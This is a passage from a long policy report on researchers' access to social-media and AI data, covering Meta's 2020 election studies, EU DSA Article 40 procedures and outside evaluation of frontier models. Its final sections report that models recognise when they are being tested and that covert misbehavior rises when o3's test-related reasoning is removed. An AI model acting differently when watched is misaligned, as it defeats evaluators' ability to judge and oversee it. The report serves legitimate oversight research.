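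Participants gave explicit consent, which removed much of the legal difficulty that had held up Social Science One. The survey organization NORC questioned them repeatedly. Its *2020 Election Research Project* describes how NORC linked their answers, with permission, to their activity on Facebook and Instagram and to the websites they visited. Some agreed to have their feeds altered. In one experiment they saw the newest posts first instead of those Facebook's algorithm favored. In others they stopped seeing posts that friends had reshared, or saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. Another experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removed political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks.

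The first four papers came out in July 2023, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta. The experiments changed what people saw, sometimes substantially, but barely changed their political attitudes. One paper's conclusion is its title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. People who no longer saw reshared posts ended up knowing less about politics.

Later papers studied people who left the platforms entirely for a while. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that people who left took part in politics less, mainly online. Those who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. A 2025 working paper listed on the *US 2020 Election Study* page of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that people who gave up Facebook for six weeks felt slightly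 better than those who gave it up for one week. The difference was 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd.

### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the project's official observer, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the outside team. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that nobody should copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained the phrase in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

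The academics had the final say on research design, methods and interpretation, but they never had the raw data. Meta normally gives that only to people on its payroll, and the academics had refused pay to protect their independence. Instead, they checked code and watched over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. They could test a newest-first feed, but Meta would not let them invent new kinds of feed that might reduce polarization. Privacy law seems unlikely to explain that refusal.

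The outside researchers also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

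Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers suggested starting with the feed experiments, which they had privately expected to show the smallest effects. Experiments are quicker to analyze than studies that combine several kinds of data, which was a legitimate reason to start with them, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines were largely favorable to Facebook.

Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner and *Science* both thought parts of Clegg's statement went beyond the results. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers appeared and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintained that the academics had "full operational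 and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account largely supports this claim with regard to how the academics worded their conclusions.

### Changing the feed during the experiment

A more technical dispute began in September 2024 over the newest-first experiment's comparison group. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and compared its participants with people who kept Facebook's ordinary feed. Around the start of November, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to the ordinary feed, designed to show people less untrustworthy election news. Courthouse News reports the critics' estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%.

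To see why this could matter, suppose people normally see 100 misleading posts in the ordinary feed and would see 90 in a newest-first feed. The algorithm then slightly increases their exposure to misleading posts. If an emergency change cuts the 100 to 76 and leaves the newest-first feed at 90, the algorithm appears to reduce that exposure.

In *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, Jackson (2024) describes the letter to *Science* in which five researchers complained that the original paper had not accounted for the changes. The journal also ran an editorial, "Context matters in social media". The editorial said that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

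The experiment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that fall, because participants were randomly assigned to them. It can't establish how the algorithm behaves in a normal month, which is what most readers wanted to know. Wagner had already made a related point in 2023, that the height of an election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce polarization. Anyone testing an AI model through its developer's servers likewise needs to know whether the model has changed since they started.

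### Twitter and CrowdTangle

Many researchers had never needed a partnership because they collected public posts through Twitter's free API for academics or through CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts from public pages. CrowdTangle had been independent until Facebook bought it. In announcing the 2020 link data, Nayak had assured researchers that they would keep their access to CrowdTangle.

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter (now X) withdrew its free academic API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Each company made the decision alone. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in the fall of 2022, said that bots and scammers were abusing free access. That is a reason to check who the users are, but academics already had to apply for their version. The Cambridge Analytica scandal also does little to explain the closure of CrowdTangle,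 because the tool tracked posts on public pages and did not provide private profiles.

Access to X has since become very expensive. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, estimates costs of $72,500 under the terms X introduced in 2026. It adds that a cap of 2 million posts a month would make the work technically unfeasible anyway.

A five-year study of the same accounts cannot easily recover if it loses its data source in the third year. The companies had not promised five years of access and could end it whenever it became expensive or awkward. Platform researchers are also often studying the company that controls their access. The Census Bureau can suspend access too, as it did for many economists in 2025, but the researchers affected are not usually studying the Bureau itself.

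*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* also compares the platforms with drug, tobacco and food companies, which have tried to influence research too. Academics studying those industries could often produce their own data. A scientist can test cigarette smoke without a tobacco company's help, but nobody outside Meta can find out what its algorithm showed to a hundred million people.

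### The Meta Content Library

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. NetLab UFRJ says the tool performs poorly. According to the lab, only researchers approved by Meta can use it, the approval process is arbitrary, and researchers must work on closed virtual machines (remote computers) from which they cannot export data.

Secure research environments normally ban exporting data, and OpenSAFELY's users never even see the patient records they analyze. But Meta's library holds posts that people chose to make public. Meta still has a reasonable case for some control, because people delete posts or make their accounts private, and a copy on a university laptop would remain after they did. UK Biobank's troubles also show the risks of letting researchers download data.

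This kind of control makes Meta's work harder to check, though. Allen and colleagues measured the bias in Facebook's link data by comparing them with an outside panel. To test the library the same way, a team would have to combine its data with outside panel data, and could do so only in an environment owned by Meta, the company under study.

NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026), the larger report to which that assessment belongs, covers 15 platforms in the EU, Britain and Brazil. NetLab UFRJ's *Foreword* reports that Brazil consistently has the lowest levels of access, and that the same companies give meaningfully more where regulation requires it. TikTok, for example, restricts its research API to researchers in the United States and Europe. These findings are evidence against the privacy argument, because if privacy law were the main obstacle, the EU, which wrote the GDPR, should be one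 of the hardest places to get data. NetLab UFRJ wants more access itself, which could bias its assessment, but TikTok's rule about which countries may apply is easy to verify.

A legal right to request platform data, such as researchers in the EU now have, may not be enough to secure access. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* that platforms have strong incentives to comply with such laws only partly or not at all.

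### Britain's taskforce

No such right is in operation in Britain. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded program, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in 2025 to work out what to do about this. The taskforce's core members are three academics and a policy specialist, so its evidence comes mainly from people who want the data.

In written evidence to Parliament in March, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026) said that platforms may supply partial data, alter it without notice or withdraw it entirely, and that some researchers abandon projects as a result. The taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), published in June, gives the example of Born in Bradford, a long-running study of children's health. Its researchers can ask children how long they spend online each day, but not much about what they see there. The researchers would like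 the children to donate their own data, but say this depends on platform cooperation that is currently opaque and discretionary.

The final report came out on September 9, 2026. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, summarizes its three recommended routes:

- Web scraping, in which researchers use software to collect public posts. Many already do this, but they risk being sued by the platforms. The taskforce wants clearer guidance soon, and Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, says that a legal safe harbor could follow.
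- Data donation, in which users request their own data from a platform and pass them to researchers. The taskforce wants a standard process.
- A data intermediary established by law, which could accredit researchers and manage secure access to data that the other routes cannot reach.

Like Social Science One, the intermediary would stand between the company and the researchers. The important difference is that it would have a legal basis, whereas King and Persily's commission could only complain when Facebook was late. The intermediary would also take the longest to build, because the government would have to settle its funding, governance and technical design.

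The taskforce does not expect any one route to be enough, and neither does Ofcom, the communications regulator, in *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*. Scraping cannot show which posts a platform's algorithm promoted to whom, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. The taskforce still wants platforms to provide APIs, especially for research that needs data in real time. In its March evidence, it asked the government to include AI systems in any framework for access.

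In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections. Boutopoulou gives this as an example of why independent access to data matters, since without it outsiders will have trouble finding out whether the protections work.

Parliament granted the necessary powers in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but as of June 2026 the government had not published a plan for using them. Ofcom can already demand data for its own purposes. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, reports that Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge to that power in October. The ruling gives Ofcom large amounts of data on how the companies moderate harmful content, but it does not give independent researchers access.

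## Researchers' legal right to platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. The DSA's strictest rules cover services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The law calls these services very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The European Commission enforces the rules for them, and the maximum fine for a breach is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

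### Public and non-public data

Suppose a university team suspects that TikTok promotes dieting videos to teenage girls. The team can see the videos, comments and view counts without special access, but not the records of which accounts saw which videos and why the algorithm chose them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, has separate rules for public and non-public data.

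Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see in a platform's online interface. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. They don't have to work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and ask only for what the research needs.

Article 40(4) covers the rest, including the viewing records. Here a public authority decides who gets access. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that vets researchers and requests platform data for them. Under Article 40(8), the team has to show seven things:

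1. Its members belong to a research organization.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed who is paying for the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal information.
5. They need these data, for this length of time, and the request is proportionate to the purpose.
6. The research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them.
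7. They will publish the results free of charge.

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. The dieting study would easily qualify, but a study of how slang spreads would have more trouble, however good the proposal. This requirement is somewhat like the Census Bureau's rule that a project must benefit the Bureau, but here the project must benefit public oversight of the company, and the company does not decide whether it does.

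The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that researchers outside the EU can apply if their research is about risks inside it. Applicants must also check whether public data would meet their needs before they seek vetted status, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

### From application to data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure for accessing non-public data. The European Commission adopted the regulation in July 2025 under powers the DSA gave it. For the TikTok team, the procedure would work as follows.

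The lead researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For TikTok, the latter is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. If she applies at home, her own regulator gives only a preliminary opinion and forwards the application to Coimisiún na Meán. Most of the designated companies have their EU base in Ireland, so this one medium-sized authority handles most of the work.

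The Irish regulator has 80 working days to either send TikTok a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The request describes the data, the start and end dates of access, and the form of access. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so other researchers can see what is possible.

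TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

If TikTok still objects, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline. If the regulator agrees, TikTok pays for the mediation, and the regulator's decision stands if the talks fail.

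| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Decision on the application | 80 working days, extendable |
| Platform's request for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator's decision on those changes | 15 days |
| Platform's request for mediation | 5 working days |
| Agreeing on a mediator and starting | 20 working days |
| Mediation | At most 40 working days |

A request that uses all of these periods takes nearly eight months, not counting any extension or lawsuit. Mediation does not prevent either side from going to court. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* warns that a platform in Ireland may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request if it believes the researcher is entitled to nothing, because the time limits are tight.

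The regulator also chooses the form of access. TikTok might have to send the data to the team, or put the data in a secure research environment run by TikTok or another organization. The environment's operator has to give each researcher a separate login, keep logs of who did what, and supply enough computing power for the project. A platform may suggest a form of access, but the regulator does not have to accept it.

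Two of the rules address problems that Facebook's partners ran into. Platforms must supply the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs (records of changes to a system). A changelog would have helped the academics who compared Facebook's feeds in 2020. A platform's commercial concerns, which could stop a project under Social Science One, also do not automatically justify a refusal. According to the regulation's preamble, they are a reason to change how researchers get the data, perhaps with stricter security.

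The regulation also removes much of the privacy argument that slowed Social Science One. Its preamble states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation in the sense of the GDPR, so a platform that hands over personal data in response to a reasoned request has a legal basis for doing so, even for sensitive categories such as political opinions. Researchers need their own legal basis and must show the regulator that they have assessed the risks.

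The procedure still favors the platform in one respect, because only the platform can ask for changes or mediation. A researcher whose application fails is told why, and the regulator may invite her to join a mediation that the platform has requested.

### Applications and approvals so far

The portal opened on October 28, 2025. By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, most of them about social media, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The topics included illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained data by then, though a Commission official said regulators were getting closer after a difficult start.

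In a talk on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported that regulators had gone through several rounds of questions with applicants but had still approved no request for non-public data (notes in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). That is the most recent report on the regime's progress. Any approval since then should be easy to find, because the regulator has to publish an overview of the request on the portal.

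On September 4, 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, was "already using" its vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The nonprofit wants to know how many people click through to websites after a search and how many just read the summary, since news publishers depend on those clicks.

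AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request at an earlier stage. The organization sent it to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules, and the regulator still had to assess it. That account dates from the filing, so approval could have come later, but Weller's statement came twelve days after Vermeulen and Lemoine's article. AlgorithmWatch had most likely applied for vetted access but not yet received it. The ordinary 80 working days would have run out around the end of February 2026, so the regulator either extended the deadline, missed it or refused the request.

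AlgorithmWatch had been waiting even longer. It first filed a request under Article 40(4) on February 17, 2024, the day the DSA was supposed to make such requests possible, to study chatbots before that year's European elections. The delegated act that regulators needed took another 20 months, arriving more than a year after the elections.

Researchers submitted 49 applications in seven months, which is a small number for a whole continent. This may be partly because they have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogs of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. A team that wants to compare platforms must also apply separately for each one.

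### A rejected application

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, led one of the first teams to get an answer, and their request was refused. Their paper, *If at first you don't succeed*, gives an unusually frank account of the reasons for the refusal.

Their subject was Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which political livestreams and hidden payments to influencers on TikTok seemed to have unfairly boosted some candidates. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks that December, so the link to systemic risk was plausible. The team wanted public videos that TikTok's research API failed to deliver reliably, along with some non-public material: how often people reshared posts outside TikTok, which posts users had reported, and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

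They applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, at about the 80-day limit. It found that they had failed five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved that they qualified as researchers at a research organization.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
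- They had not justified the data and the time period they asked for.
- They had not explained what they would publish and how this would protect personal data.

By elimination, the two conditions they met were probably funding disclosure and research purpose. The regulator apparently accepted that the subject was suitable, but it objected to the paperwork and safeguards.

Some of the failures had little to do with the applicants themselves. Both authors have full-time university jobs, which is about the easiest requirement to prove, but they failed it because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern an application filed in the Netherlands, and learned that Irish law governed the whole decision. On independence, the delegated act requires "a declaration", and its preamble suggests that this can be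 enough, but the Irish regulator evidently wanted more detail.

The security finding is harder to dismiss. The team had used the kind of data plan that had won it research grants, but a funding agency has much less to lose from a leak than the people whose political viewing habits are in the files. UK Biobank's experience shows the risk of relying on universities' assurances. Goanta and Iamnitchi themselves think a heavy burden of proof is appropriate for data this sensitive.

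The team also applied too early. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's guidance for applicants on February 20, the day after the refusal. Two members of the team had taken part in an earlier pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so if they could not guess what the regulator wanted, few other applicants could have.

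They advise treating the application as a legal procedure that a university undertakes, with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer involved from the start, and add that weak applications take up places in a long queue. This advice is sensible, but it favors large, rich universities. Projects that involve several institutions will also need contracts between them. A graduate student without a legal department would probably do better to look for public data.

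### X and public data

Regulators have apparently not yet sent any reasoned requests, so the Commission can't punish a platform for ignoring one. Enforcement has concerned public data, which platforms have had to give researchers access to since 2023 and for which they handle applications themselves.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers public data, and the rest was for deceptive design and problems with X's archive of advertisements. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) goes through the Commission's reasoning, which became public early when Republicans on a US House committee posted the decision on X and described it as evidence of censorship. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which has had trouble getting data from X, and Seiling coordinates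 a project that monitors requests for platform data, but the details they report come from the decision itself.

For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. It sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month, while giving them two weeks to answer its questions. It would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application because of a different one.

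X defended its refusals partly by reading the law narrowly. Article 40(12) requires researchers to use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to exclude studies that also covered other regions, and studies of how people misuse the platform rather than how X designed it. It also turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection.

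The Commission rejected all of this. Under its reading, a researcher in Chicago who collects posts about elections worldwide to understand campaigns against European elections contributes to knowledge of risks in the EU. The word "solely" limits what she may do with the data, not which countries she may study. If the data leave the EU, X must ensure that the transfer complies with the GDPR. X also cannot require her to have a university post or steer her toward its paid service, which offered equivalent data for $5,000 a month or more.

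The decision also protects scraping, which X's terms forbade. The Commission held that a platform may not use a contract to ban eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and that researchers do not need to ask permission first. X can still detect and block scrapers, and a blocked researcher then has to prove that she is eligible. The Commission did not find a breach in how long X gave researchers access.

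X's plan to comply, which the Commission accepted on July 16, 2026, promises free access, faster screening and new terms on scraping. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission clarified several points and then accepted the plan. X has until mid-January 2027 to put it into effect, and an outside audit will follow. Even if X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for access that the law promised them in 2023.

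### Meta and TikTok

On October 24, 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were also breaking the rules on public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* describes the complaint that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

Researchers' reports suggest that approval rates are a poor measure of access, because researchers can be approved and still not have usable data. Bruns noted at a conference in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. But Goanta and Iamnitchi sought TikTok's public videos through a regulator because TikTok's API was incomplete and full of errors.

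According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the GDPR with the DSA. Meta said it disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the DSA.

TikTok has a stronger case here than it would against a reasoned request, because the delegated act's assurance about legal obligations concerns Article 40(4), and no regulator checks researchers before a platform gives them access to public data. A platform that approves the wrong person could face complaints under privacy law. But privacy concerns do not explain data that are incomplete or wrong. The European Data Protection Board has since adopted the final version of its general guidance, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA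 and the GDPR* (2026).

The case against Meta has moved faster on other subjects. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge the company's decisions. Both issues had been part of the same findings in 2025. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions no commitment on researchers' access. On December 3, the Commission accused Meta of a further breach, over scam advertisements.

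### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings OpenAI under Article 40. The DSA has no category for AI models or chatbots. ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web, and its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI's duties under the designation begin in January 2027.

Many people use ChatGPT without searching for anything, and it is unclear how far the designation extends beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and argue that the chat function could be one. They add that even a narrow reading would lead researchers to study the model itself, because its training and design affect which sources it selects and how it presents them. This seems right for search answers, but less obviously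 so for a conversation in which, say, a lonely teenager asks for advice and the model consults no website.

Article 40(12) may be of limited use for studying ChatGPT. Anyone can see a post on X, but ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, and other people's conversations are private. A researcher can type in her own questions and record the answers, but nobody has tested whether those answers are "publicly accessible" in the law's sense. If they are, OpenAI could not forbid her from collecting thousands of them with software.

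She might get more from Article 40(4). If she wanted to know whether ChatGPT sends readers to a shrinking number of news sites before an election, she could ask for anonymized records of searches, the pages ChatGPT retrieved for each, the ones it cited, and how often people clicked. She could also ask for the results of tests that OpenAI ran before changing how the system picks sources. These requests resemble the examples in the delegated act, which include data on recommendations, users' exposure to content and tests of new features. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would probably decide. If she applied in January and there was no extension, she could expect an answer around the beginning of May 2027.

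### Whether "data" could include a model's internals

A more ambitious researcher might suspect that ChatGPT infers its users' politics and selects news sources to match. Search records could show that conservatives and liberals get different sources, but that may be because the two groups phrase their questions differently. To find out whether the model represents a user's politics internally, she would want to train a classifier on its activations, as in Casper and colleagues' example. Her purpose fits Article 40(4), but it is much less certain that activations are "data".

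Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymous numbers. Annabell focuses on researchers in the humanities and social sciences, who may want other kinds of material, but an AI company could use the same tactic.

There are decent arguments for a broad reading. The delegated act takes its definition of a secure environment from another EU law, the Data Governance Act, which defines data as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information". A file of activations would meet that definition, and weights might. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the Commission knew of this definition and didn't adopt it. The delegated act's examples include the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations. In a modern recommendation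 system, these can include lists of numbers that a model has computed to represent each user's tastes, which are not very different from activations that represent a user's politics. Under the delegated act, the list of examples may also evolve, and researchers may request data missing from a platform's catalog.

The main difficulty with activations is that they usually no longer exist when a researcher requests them, because the company has little reason to keep them. A platform may object to a request because it does not have the data, and the delegated act gives non-existence as an example of a valid reason. A researcher could ask OpenAI to run the model again on saved conversations and record the activations, but she would then be asking the company to perform an experiment for her. The explanatory text accompanying the delegated act, in a Council of the EU document, describes Article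 40 as giving access to "the data they hold". An obligation to share existing records does not easily extend to creating new ones. Gradients raise the same problem.

OpenAI does hold its models' weights, but it could still object on the other ground, because weights are among the most valuable trade secrets a company can have and their theft would be a serious security failure. This objection would not necessarily prevent access, since commercial concerns are supposed to change the form access takes. A regulator could in theory let the researcher run approved analyses on OpenAI's servers without copying anything. That would in effect be white-box access under a public law, which no other regime described so far offers.

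Article 40(8) would still require her to show that her request is necessary and proportionate. OpenAI could argue that search records, or thousands of test questions with small changes in wording, would answer her question at much lower risk. The AuditBench results would support this argument, because the best tool in that benchmark did not use the model's internals.

The structure of the law also counts against her. Article 40(3), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission or the platform's home regulator demand an explanation of "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of algorithmic systems. Researchers have no such right. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a company's databases and algorithms. When the lawmakers wanted algorithms examined, they said so explicitly and gave the power to public authorities. Article 72 is the stronger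 evidence because it names algorithms separately. Article 40(3) deals with explanations and supplements the regulators' own right to data under Article 40(1), so it arguably does not show what "data" excludes.

On balance, the text supports requests for stored records of what a system did, including the scores it gave to different sources if OpenAI keeps them. It gives researchers a weak claim to activations and a weaker one to weights. No court has ruled on this, and the regulator went almost a year without approving a request for ordinary platform data, so its first approvals are unlikely to cover a language model's internals.

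A vetted researcher could still influence what regulators look at. If she found in the search records that ChatGPT cited different newspapers to conservatives and liberals who asked the same question, Article 40(8) would require her to publish the finding. The Commission could then order OpenAI to explain how the system chooses its sources, and use its separate powers under the AI Act to evaluate the underlying model.

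## Outside access to closed frontier models so far

No law yet gives outside researchers a reliable way to study a closed model's internals, so they mostly depend on what its developer will allow. Developers do invite some outsiders in. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists others, including METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

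### Depth, time and terms

Most evaluators get only black-box access, through an API, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the program for an event in Brussels on November 16. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software for working with private data, so it has a stake in the problem, but others describe the same situation. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

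Some evaluators get additional privileges, such as higher query limits, cheaper API use and permission to fine-tune (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). A few people work directly with the weights, but they tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

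Outside evaluators' time with a model can be as limited as their depth of access. In 2025, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

Some testers have gained deeper access since then. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test models with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024. These agreements help government testers more than independent ones. In May, Apollo Research was still asking that evaluators get at least the model's unedited written reasoning, its activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and permission to fine-tune.

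Its main reason is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the model's rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary API customer could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the reasoning while the model is working.

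Even the full written reasoning may not be enough, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. In its own tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of such suspicion at a rate of 6.5% in the model's activations, against 0.8% in its written reasoning. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same kind of access that the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but an evaluator who has only the model's answers cannot check Anthropic's 6.5% figure.

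The terms are voluntary, which leaves evaluators with little leverage. If an evaluator asks for another two weeks, or for proof that nobody is logging its prompts, the company can end the arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that the exact terms of access are not public. Results often reach the public through the developer. Apollo, for example, refers readers to system cards for some of its latest findings. Companies issue these reports with new models and decide what goes into them. By contrast, Facebook promised its academic partners in 2020 that it could not block their papers.

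Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some companies are fairly open while others allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. Academics with no evaluation contract are usually limited to API credits or to studying open models on a service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. OpenAI and Anthropic also give selected defensive security researchers special access to models that are good at finding software flaws. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some of these researchers are unsure what kind of access they have.

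### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Questions about weapons or hacking may themselves be dangerous. A company that knows how an evaluator will score its model can also raise the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognized official emissions tests and behaved differently on the road.

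An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API sends the developer every question. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't verify that. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. P_M is the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the equivalents with the roles reversed. The problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

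P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. She asks for the model's activations to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The owner wants to keep the activations private because they might help a thief reconstruct the model, so the first overlap contains the activations. The evaluator wants to keep her questions private. The owner doesn't need the questions themselves, but does need to know that she is staying within the agreed limits. If the owner can check this only by reading her prompts, the second overlap contains the prompts.

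The owner in this example needs an assurance, and usually gets it by reading the prompts. If the owner could get it another way, the second overlap would disappear. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the same intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

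Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to secret tests. The first is that the public can't judge the quality of a test it can't see. They propose accrediting evaluators and publishing more about tests on less sensitive subjects. The second is that developers know their own models best and could help if they knew what the evaluator was doing. Anthropic made this point after METR (then called ARC) tested one of its models. When Anthropic saw the final report, it realized it could have helped find more worrying behavior. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the test. Evaluators may then waste time rediscovering things the company already knew, but an independent result seems worth that.

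### The 2024 enclave trial

A hardware enclave, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, can also give both sides their assurances. In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute. They put the model and the test questions in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and each side could approve or reject every computation.

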